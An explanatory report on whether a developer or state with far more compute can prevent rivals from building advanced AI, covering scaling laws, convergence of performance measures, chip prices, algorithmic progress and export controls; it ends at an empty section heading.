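# Compute Concentration and Whether a Leader Can Prevent Rivals from Building Advanced AI

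## What preventing a rival would require

Compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). It comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. A few companies and two countries, the United States and China, hold most of it. More compute has generally produced more capable AI systems, so a company or state with far more compute than anyone else might be able to prevent others from building advanced AI, or might only be able to delay them.

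Suppose one developer has ten times the compute of the next, which is a realistic ratio. In 2025, the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

A gap of that size did not protect OpenAI's lead in reasoning models for long. In 2024 the company released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4×10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and that o1 took ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

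### Three outcomes

Whether OpenAI "failed to prevent" R1 depends on what prevention means. A leader *shuts out* a rival if the rival never reaches some fixed capability, such as everything the leader's best model can do today. It *delays* a rival if the rival reaches that capability later than it otherwise would have. It *stays ahead* if its best system is always better than the rival's, even if the rival keeps matching the leader's old results.

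The usual measure is the capability lag, the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of a model's general ability into a single score. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on that index by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. American developers stayed ahead for the whole period, but no level of the index stayed out of Chinese developers' reach for more than 14 months.

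The Chinese developers might have lagged even without efforts to exclude them, so the lag alone does not show how much those efforts delayed them. Estimating the delay requires guessing what would have happened otherwise.

If all developers benefit equally from cheaper chips and better methods, the biggest spenders keep their lead, but any given capability still spreads to their rivals. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to two effects. Reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers reach it. The same money also buys more performance, so the biggest spender moves on to new capabilities.

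Which outcome matters depends on the leader's goal. A government that fears a model able to help design a biological weapon cares about a fixed level of capability, and owning a better model is little comfort if the dangerous one spreads. A trading firm may care only about the profit it makes from being slightly better than its competitors. Staying ahead also requires that performance can still improve. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and left later leaders almost no room to do better.

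A lead can also be too small to matter much. Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might confer one over rivals with today's systems but not over rivals only slightly behind. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes a time-limited first-mover advantage from a lead that compounds until the follower cannot recover. The second kind would come close to shutting a rival out, even if nobody denied the rival chips.

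### What compute is and how developers spend it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers and running the model applies them, and both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, do many of these operations in parallel. The largest projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips.

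One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Computing work is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a number format common in training. Chips never sustain their peak speed, partly because they wait for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of peak during the main phase of training. At a quarter of peak speed, one H100 would need about five hundred years to do the work behind R1, and ten thousand would need less than three weeks.

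Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic) by the H100's. By this measure, one H100 is equivalent to about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or about 16 of Google's much older TPU v3 chips.

The unit can mislead because it ignores memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed and so counts as a full equivalent, although it exchanges data more slowly. The omission matters more for running models than for training them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the institute's findings, reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

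Developers put compute to three main uses:

- Experiments, which show what methods work. Generating artificial training data belongs here too, as do the rehearsals for a big run that Epoch AI calls "derisking runs".
- Final training runs, which produce the models that a company releases.
- Serving users, which means running finished models to answer their requests. The technical term is inference.

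Final training runs get most of the public attention but account for a small part of spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, and that final runs took 9.6 per cent of it. The figure was 12.3 per cent at Zhipu and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both of which spent far less in total. Serving users is a separate expense, and took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

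With these proportions, a tenfold gap in total compute can be much smaller in final training runs. If the leader has 100 units of compute and uses half to serve its users and a tenth of the rest for final runs, those runs get 5 units. A follower with 10 units, no users and MiniMax's proportions would put about 2.3 units into final runs, which narrows the gap there to roughly twofold. The gap in experiments would remain wide, at 45 units against fewer than 8. This estimate is crude, since it mixes companies and years and treats dollars as if they were operations. Still, a follower that could learn the results of the leader's experiments would overcome much of its disadvantage.

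There is limited evidence that followers do this. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier (the highest capability any developer has reached) should need fewer experiments and so devote a larger share to final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Zhipu does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a model that may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on only a few. So even if a leader keeps a rival from training a model, the rival could still use one if it got hold of a copy.

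Chip counts also leave out the quality of a developer's methods, which effective compute takes into account. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the gain in efficiency over a baseline method. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as the baseline has the same effective compute as a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with baseline methods. Improvements in methods include better training data, which may account for most of the gain. Some methods give a larger gain in large runs than in small ones, and those methods favour whoever has more chips.

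### The inputs a leader would have to restrict

Pilz and colleagues write the path from money to performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

A developer invests i dollars in compute. The function f_h, which depends on the price of hardware, converts the dollars into operations, and f_a, the efficiency of the developer's algorithms, converts the operations into performance p. The simplest version of this model assumes that anyone with money can buy chips and that developers have only the capabilities of the AI models they train themselves. Neither assumption holds for a rival that a leader is trying to exclude, so the rival's performance also depends on its access to chips and what it learns from the leader.

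| What the rival depends on | What the leader would have to do | What the rival could turn to instead |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Win its customers and put off its investors | Government funding, or profits from another business |
| Price of chips | Keep computation from getting cheaper for the rival | Older chips, longer runs, methods that need fewer operations |
| Access to chips | Block purchase, rental and smuggling, and keep the rival from making its own | Any of those routes that stays open |
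| Methods | Keep its own discoveries secret and hinder the rival's research | Published work, newly hired staff, independent discovery |
| Learning from the leader | Withhold its best models and guard their parameters and outputs | Models from other developers, including those that anyone can download |

The leader's main difficulty is in the right-hand column. R1 is an example of methods substituting for chips. A rival willing to overpay can do without cheap chips. A rival can also train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation, and gain some of the capability that took the leader a huge training run from a modest run of its own.

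None of these replacements is complete. Epoch AI points out that a technique narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, since a tenfold gap stays tenfold when both sides benefit equally. It doubts that followers invent better methods faster than leaders do, or that copying helps them enough. It expects distillation to narrow a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, but calls the evidence limited.

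That is a good argument that a leader with ten times the compute can stay ahead, but a much weaker argument that it can keep rivals from building advanced AI. A method that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged but still brings the follower closer to any fixed target. Cheaper chips do the same. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49 per cent a year since 2023, and at that pace an unchanged budget buys ten times as much computation in a little under six years. Better methods, which by most estimates cut the compute needed for a given result several-fold each year, would make the follower's wait much shorter.

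A leader that restricts only chips therefore merely delays its rivals. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI, reaches a similar view. He argues that governments trying to restrain AI development everywhere would have to control existing chips, the production of new ones, research into algorithms and already trained models together. Without some limits on research, he thinks, they could probably not hold progress back for more than a few months. He also thinks that the spread of hardware would be difficult to reverse, and that progress in algorithms or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse.

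### Companies against companies, states against states

A company can outbid its competitors for chips, sign exclusive contracts, hire away their researchers, keep its methods secret and hold back its best models, but it cannot forbid others to sell them chips. Competition law may stop it from denying rivals an input or customers they need to compete, which lawyers call foreclosure.

Most developers also lack the control over chips that such a plan would need. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and even the largest developers use only part of the world's supply, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows. The cloud companies that own the chips are better placed. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, examined these companies' deals with AI developers in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and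 AI Developers* (2025). They warned that such deals may make it more expensive for developers to switch suppliers and may deprive start-ups of key inputs, but took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

A state can restrict sales to foreign rivals through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods or services to certain foreign buyers and bind every seller under the state's authority. These controls are unusually powerful in the chip industry because some steps of production have a single supplier. TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A company shares these suppliers with its competitors, but a government with enough influence over them can cut off a whole country. Controls on foreign buyers do not help American developers exclude each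 other, however, so a state could succeed in stopping foreign rivals while its own companies still faced domestic ones.

The rival is also a state. It can replace lost investors with public money, pay for a chip industry that no private firm would finance, and use spies to try to steal the leader's models. Advocates of strict controls tend to ask for less than shutting it out. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter American limits on China to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. This modest goal is more telling because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from such limits.

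A rival state might also retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* adds the possibility of military strikes. If they are right, an attempt to shut out a rival state becomes more dangerous as it gets closer to succeeding, provided the rival can see what is happening and can reach the leader's data centres.

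## How much advantage more training compute buys

A leader with ten times a rival's compute does not get a model ten times as good. Researchers have measured the returns to compute most carefully for pretraining, the phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. They score the predictions by the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token.

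A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the training compute. Its usual form is

L = A·C^(−α) + L0

where C is the training compute in FLOP. Researchers find the constants A, α and L0 by fitting the formula to many smaller training runs. L0 is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible error, and more compute shrinks only that. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7, values that go back to a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues known as Chinchilla.

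With α = 0.155, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.155), or about 0.70, a cut of 30 per cent. Halving that error takes 2^(1/0.155) times the compute, or roughly 90 times. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage, from 1.90 for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.84 for a run of 10²⁵. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the right token rises from 14.9 to 15.8 per cent, and under the formula it could never exceed 18.3 per cent.

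Small differences in loss can still matter. According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, an ideal statistical test would need an average of about 43 tokens of text to tell those two models apart with 95 per cent reliability. Average loss can also hide large differences on rare tokens. A model that has learned arithmetic predicts the answers to sums much better than one that has not, but sums make up a tiny part of most text.

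Estimates of α differ. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's team had stopped its fitting procedure too early and rounded its published constants too coarsely. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used the corrected fit to derive an exponent of 0.178. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 34 per cent, and about 50 times halves it. Other estimates are much lower, around 0.05, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists several. Many of these come from formulas that leave out L0 and treat the whole loss as reducible. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), this omission can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

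Extrapolation is a bigger problem than the choice between 0.155 and 0.178. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the resulting curves to runs 300 times larger than any in the data. Curves that fit equally well gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. So the figure of 90 is reasonably accurate for the runs that researchers have measured, but it is a weak guide to much larger ones.

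Developers nevertheless plan with this formula. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model from Microsoft AI, describes how the team uses it to judge every proposed change to the training method. The team trains a series of increasingly large models with the new method, then calculates how much more compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. The report notes that the apparent benefit of new methods and datasets often shrinks as the compute budget grows. Methods whose benefit shrinks in this way help a follower with small runs more than a leader with large ones.

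### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the scaling law to ask what happens to a lead over time. They imagine two developers who start with the same training budget, $1,000 in their example. The follower spends the same sum on each new model for ever, while the leader multiplies its spending by g_i each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware, which multiplies the compute per dollar by g_h each year, and from algorithmic progress, which multiplies the value of that compute by g_a. After t years the gap in loss is

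ΔL = A·[(g_a·g_h)^t·C0]^(−α) − A·[(g_a·g_h·g_i)^t·C0]^(−α)

where C0 is the compute that the starting budget bought. L0 has dropped out because it is the same for both. The paper sets g_h at 1.4, g_a at 2.8 and g_i at 3.57. With these values the follower's reducible error falls by 19 per cent a year and the leader's by 34 per cent.

| Years | Leader's spending as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's reducible error (start = 100) | Leader's reducible error | Gap |
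|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 65 | 44 | 21 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| 5 | 580 | 35 | 13 | 22 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 15 | 200 million | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The gap first widens, because the leader's error falls faster. It narrows once the leader has little error left to remove while the follower still has plenty. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the date of the peak:

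t = ln[ln(g_a·g_h·g_i) / ln(g_a·g_h)] / (α·ln g_i)

The exponent α affects when the peak occurs, but not whether there is one. With the paper's values, the peak comes at about 3.3 years. The higher exponent of 0.178 moves it up to 2.9 years, while an older exponent of 0.057 delays it to about ten years, according to the paper.

The time until the gap peaks is counted from when the follower's budget was last enough to train a leading model. The paper dates this to 2017 for a budget of $1,000. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 may have cost in 2019, the paper's model predicts that the gap peaks in the early to mid-2020s. A rival that could match today's leader and then froze its budget would therefore see the gap widen for about three more years.

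The follower's capability lag can keep growing even after the gap in loss has begun to shrink. On these assumptions, the follower needs ten years to reach the loss that the leader reached in a little over five, and its lag grows by almost six months every year.

Real rivals also raise their budgets. If a follower always spends a tenth as much as the leader, the gap in loss shrinks from the start, because it is always 30 per cent of the follower's reducible error, which is falling. The lag stays fixed at the time the leader takes to increase its effective compute tenfold, which is between ten and eleven months at a growth rate of 14-fold a year (3.57 × 1.4 × 2.8). Epoch AI's measured lag of four to 14 months for Chinese models is in the same range, although it also reflects factors left out of this calculation, such as learning from the leader.

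The paper's own test against data was inconclusive. It compared the best score of any model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with the best score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run, and found that the gap shrank. When it instead grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap stayed constant or widened.

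### Measures that converge and measures that do not

Loss has a floor, so two developers who both keep improving must end up close together in loss. Other measures of performance have no such limit. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out which measures converge. The paper revises the earlier argument, and all three earlier authors are on its team.

Let P(C) be the performance of a model trained with effective compute C. The authors assume only that P is smooth and never falls as C rises. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a, with both factors above 1. A measure is *meek* if, for every such a and b and every starting point C0,

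P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0 as t → ∞

and *mighty* if it is not. On a meek measure the gap eventually vanishes. On a mighty one it persists, though it may stay constant instead of growing.

The main theorem is that every measure with an upper bound is meek. This is because performance never falls as compute increases and cannot pass the bound, so it must approach some highest value. The leader gets close to that value first, but the follower's compute also grows without limit, so the follower approaches the same value.

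This proof works only if a is greater than 1. If a follower's effective compute stopped growing, the follower would stay where it was, and the gap would be permanent even on a bounded measure. To keep a rival from reaching a fixed capability, a leader would therefore have to stop the growth of the rival's effective compute before the rival got there. Slowing that growth would only delay the rival, which is why Fogelson and colleagues describe compute controls as a delay when bounded measures are the right ones to use.

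An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, given a technical condition that rules out erratic growth. While log C rises by a fixed amount each time compute grows tenfold, log log C does so only each time compute is squared, for instance from 10¹² to 10²⁴ and then to 10⁴⁸. If a measure grows exactly as fast as log log C, the gap settles at a constant, log(log b / log a). This standard is very demanding, and the paper's main examples of unbounded measures grow far faster than log log C as training compute rises.

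Success rate and task length show how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^n. On a task of fixed length this can never exceed 100 per cent, so the success rate is meek. Now fix the chance of success at q and ask how long a task the model can manage. The answer is

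n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

which grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

If a follower errs on 1 per cent of steps and a leader errs on 0.1 per cent, they complete ten-step tasks 90 and 99 per cent of the time. The longest tasks they can complete half the time have about 69 and 693 steps. If both become ten times less likely to err, their success rates on ten-step tasks rise to 99.0 and 99.9 per cent, and those task lengths rise to about 693 and 6,930 steps. The gap in success rate shrinks from nine percentage points to about one, while the gap in task length grows tenfold. The model is crude because a real AI agent can notice and correct a mistake, but in other fields, too, the gap narrows on one measure and widens on another.

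| What the model does | A measure that converges | A related measure that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answers test questions | Percentage correct | Number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) |
| Carries out long tasks | Success rate on a one-hour task | Length of task it completes half the time |
| Plays a game with no draws | Win rate against a fixed opponent | Playing strength, if strength has no limit |
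| Misbehaves in a safety test | How often it misbehaves | Expected harm, if each incident can do ever more damage |

The right measure of a leader's advantage depends on what the user needs. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours of work and wants each piece to be correct, so cheap models will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects and will always gain from using the leading model. Some dangers, such as help in making a biological weapon, have a capability threshold that the follower will eventually pass too. Others, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit, have no obvious limit.

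Winner-takes-all contests do not fit the framework, because the reward depends on rank and not on the size of the lead. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores best, the developer with more compute can keep winning even as its margin shrinks. In chess, a program on a cheap smartphone can beat any human champion, so the extra strength of a larger program is worthless against people, though it may decide a match between two programs.

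The theorems also leave open how long convergence takes, and the paper stresses that the gap may widen for years first. It illustrates this with a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In the illustration, both developers start level in March 2023, the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, and the follower moves along the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. With those values, the gap in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026, falls to about 13 points at the start of 2030, and almost disappears by 2040. The gap in time horizon grows from about seven hours in late 2026 to about 300 hours in 2030, and keeps growing.

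These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, and the real trend has sped up. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026. The assumption that developers share all progress is also doubtful. A leader that kept its best methods secret would slow the follower and lengthen the transition, but the follower would still converge with the leader on bounded measures as long as some progress reached it.

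### Compute and "secret sauce" in real models

If secret methods mattered more than compute, a lead in chips would be worth much less than the scaling law suggests. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the regression

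logit(score) = constant + β·log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln[p/(1 − p)], which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures what one company does better than others with the same compute at the same time, which the authors call its "secret sauce". The residual captures what is specific to a single model.

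Ten times as much training compute raised the logit of a model's score by 0.79. That would lift a score of 50 per cent to 69, but a score of 90 per cent only to 95. Shared progress reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last years of the data.

Differences between developers were larger. A small developer would have needed about 61 times as much compute to match either Nvidia or Microsoft, the two most efficient developers. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. With compute, date and developer held constant, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

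Compute still accounted for most of the performance of frontier models. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent after a correction for guessing. The best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent with nearly 5,000 times the estimated compute. The authors attribute 77 per cent of the first model's performance and 88 per cent of the second's to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90 per cent. The extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than the actual increase. Shared progress and the developer effect also helped, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which offset those gains.

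That headline figure applies only to the top of the field. Across all 809 models, compute explains about a third of the variation in scores. The frontier result compares only two models, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. Compute remains the largest contributor when the analysis excludes models with such estimates. The developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the study gives little evidence about whether these leading companies have better secret methods than small developers.

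The study probably understates how much DeepSeek achieved with few chips. It ranks DeepSeek as the least efficient of the major developers, only 2.3 times as efficient as the small ones. But it puts the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 at about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly fifteen times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The difference is probably due to the study calculating training compute as six times a model's total parameters times its training tokens, even though V3 uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

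Methods mattered much more for less capable models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a score of 15 per cent fell about 50-fold over the period, and nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Among the major developers, shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally. Some of those methods involve distillation from a larger model, and the small model's total excludes the compute used to train the larger one. Even so, a follower that wants only last year's capability needs far less compute than the leader used, and the amount needed falls each year.

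Taken at face value, the study supports the view that a compute lead helps a developer stay ahead but does not prevent others from reaching any given score. However, the evidence is narrow, because the data end in March 2025, before much of the recent growth in AI capability, and the main results rest on one exam. Repeating the analysis with a mathematics test gave similar results, with compute responsible for about three quarters of frontier performance and shared progress worth a factor of 11. The main analysis also excludes ten reasoning models because data on the compute they use while answering were not available. When they were included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, although compute was still the main factor.

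### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Lower pretraining loss alone does not seem to explain recent progress on long tasks. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible error, with α = 0.155, the growth in effective compute that Fogelson and colleagues assume would lengthen the tasks a model can manage by about 46 per cent a year. Task length has instead doubled every seven months, which is growth of more than 200 per cent a year. One likely reason for the faster growth is reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which the model attempts problems and is adjusted to favour the approaches that score well.

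*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as reinforcement learning compute grows. The share rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. The study used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Because of the ceiling, a compute leader's advantage on a fixed set of problems still eventually shrinks, but reinforcement learning can change how large that advantage is before then.

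Before performance reaches the ceiling, the gains are close to log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. Microsoft AI reports such gains over thousands of training steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports them, along with smooth improvement on problems the model had not seen in training. While gains are log-linear, a tenfold lead in compute keeps its full value as both developers advance, whereas under the pretraining law its value would shrink. However, both companies were describing their own products, and neither could observe where the trend ends.

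A lead in pretraining also carries over. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They found that the share of puzzles solved follows

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

where L_pt is the loss after pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning and C_ref a fixed reference amount. A better pretrained model reached a higher score with the same reinforcement learning. A model pretrained on more data also gained more from each further tenfold increase.

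The developer with the larger pretraining budget therefore benefits twice, and a rival cannot easily make up for weak pretraining with more reinforcement learning. The best split between the two did shift as budgets grew. For the smallest model in one comparison, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern, but all of these models are tiny by commercial standards. A follower could also avoid the problem by starting from a strong pretrained model that someone else has released.

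The gains from reinforcement learning are less general than those from pretraining. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two mid-sized models on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The paper's predictions for later training were also more reliable in some subjects than in others. A leader therefore cannot assume that a large investment in one field will give it a lead in another.

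The same experiments address a longstanding dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. In many cases, especially in mathematics, the trained model was more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but the original model solved more problems when both had 1,024 attempts at each. On one planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, training improved first-attempt success and also raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Where the original model does better with many attempts, a follower without much reinforcement learning could make up some of the difference by generating many answers and checking them, provided the answers are easy to check.

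Developers can also use compute to run a model, rather than train it, by letting the model reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that a developer could halve either training compute or running compute, double the other, and get the same performance. This would let a rival with a smaller model catch up on selected problems by using more compute on each answer. Meta instead runs several agents in parallel on one problem, which improves results without making the user wait much longer.

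Extra reasoning also has diminishing returns. In board games, playing strength eventually levels off as a program gets more computing time per move, and Fogelson and colleagues note sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon. But a leader can also spread its extra chips across separate tasks. Ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of a model, and the amount of work they complete isn't capped the way a test score is. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much that work would be worth economically. It could matter a great deal if the tasks include AI research.

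## How falling costs bring followers to the same capability

In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues, who collected these figures, attribute the fall to chips that perform more operations per dollar and methods that need fewer operations for the same result.

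### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. For each quarter, it divided the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them. Gundlach and colleagues used a factor of 1.4 a year in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a little lower than Epoch AI's 1.49. Their figure agrees with an older Epoch AI analysis, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which found that operations per dollar doubled about every two years for chips used in machine learning.

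Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A follower may therefore gain very little for a year or more and then a great deal at once, if it can buy the new generation of chips.

These are purchase prices, and a follower that rents its chips may face a different trend. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the cost of renting an H100 had risen by 40 per cent by the spring of 2026, and attributes the rise to a surge in demand for AI services. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that, in the year to October, rents rose by 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the newer B200 and 160 per cent for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

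A shortage of memory chips has also pushed up purchase prices. One Blackwell workstation chip cost about $8,565 when Nvidia launched it in March 2025 and $16,000 by August 2026, according to *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* in The New Indian Express. The newspaper adds that large technology companies can protect themselves with long-term supply agreements, while start-ups may have to pay more. Costs are still falling over the long run, but a small developer can't count on a drop in any particular year.

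### Better methods

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more than estimates of chip prices. The factor of 2.8 a year in *Meek Models* comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated it from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Using later data, Epoch AI gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for the yearly factor.

Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates with its main method that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. Two alternative methods give yearly falls of 10-fold and 20-fold.

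The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated a still higher range by looking only at the most efficient models. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. The post forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

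This approach depends on very few models at each level. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, it would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, now guesses 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence shoddy but thinks it unlikely that several methods would all point to rapid progress by chance.

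The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure describes catching up, so it includes gains from distillation, which lets a follower copy an existing capability cheaply but does little to help a leader reach a new one. This is a reason to prefer the higher estimates when considering followers, although those estimates partly reflect learning from the leader rather than better methods in general.

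*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, of which better algorithms account for about threefold. The threefold figure is close to the 2024 estimate for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is a coincidence, because the two figures describe different processes. Lower running costs help a follower that can already obtain a capable model, but they don't help it train one.

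### Why large runs gain more than small ones

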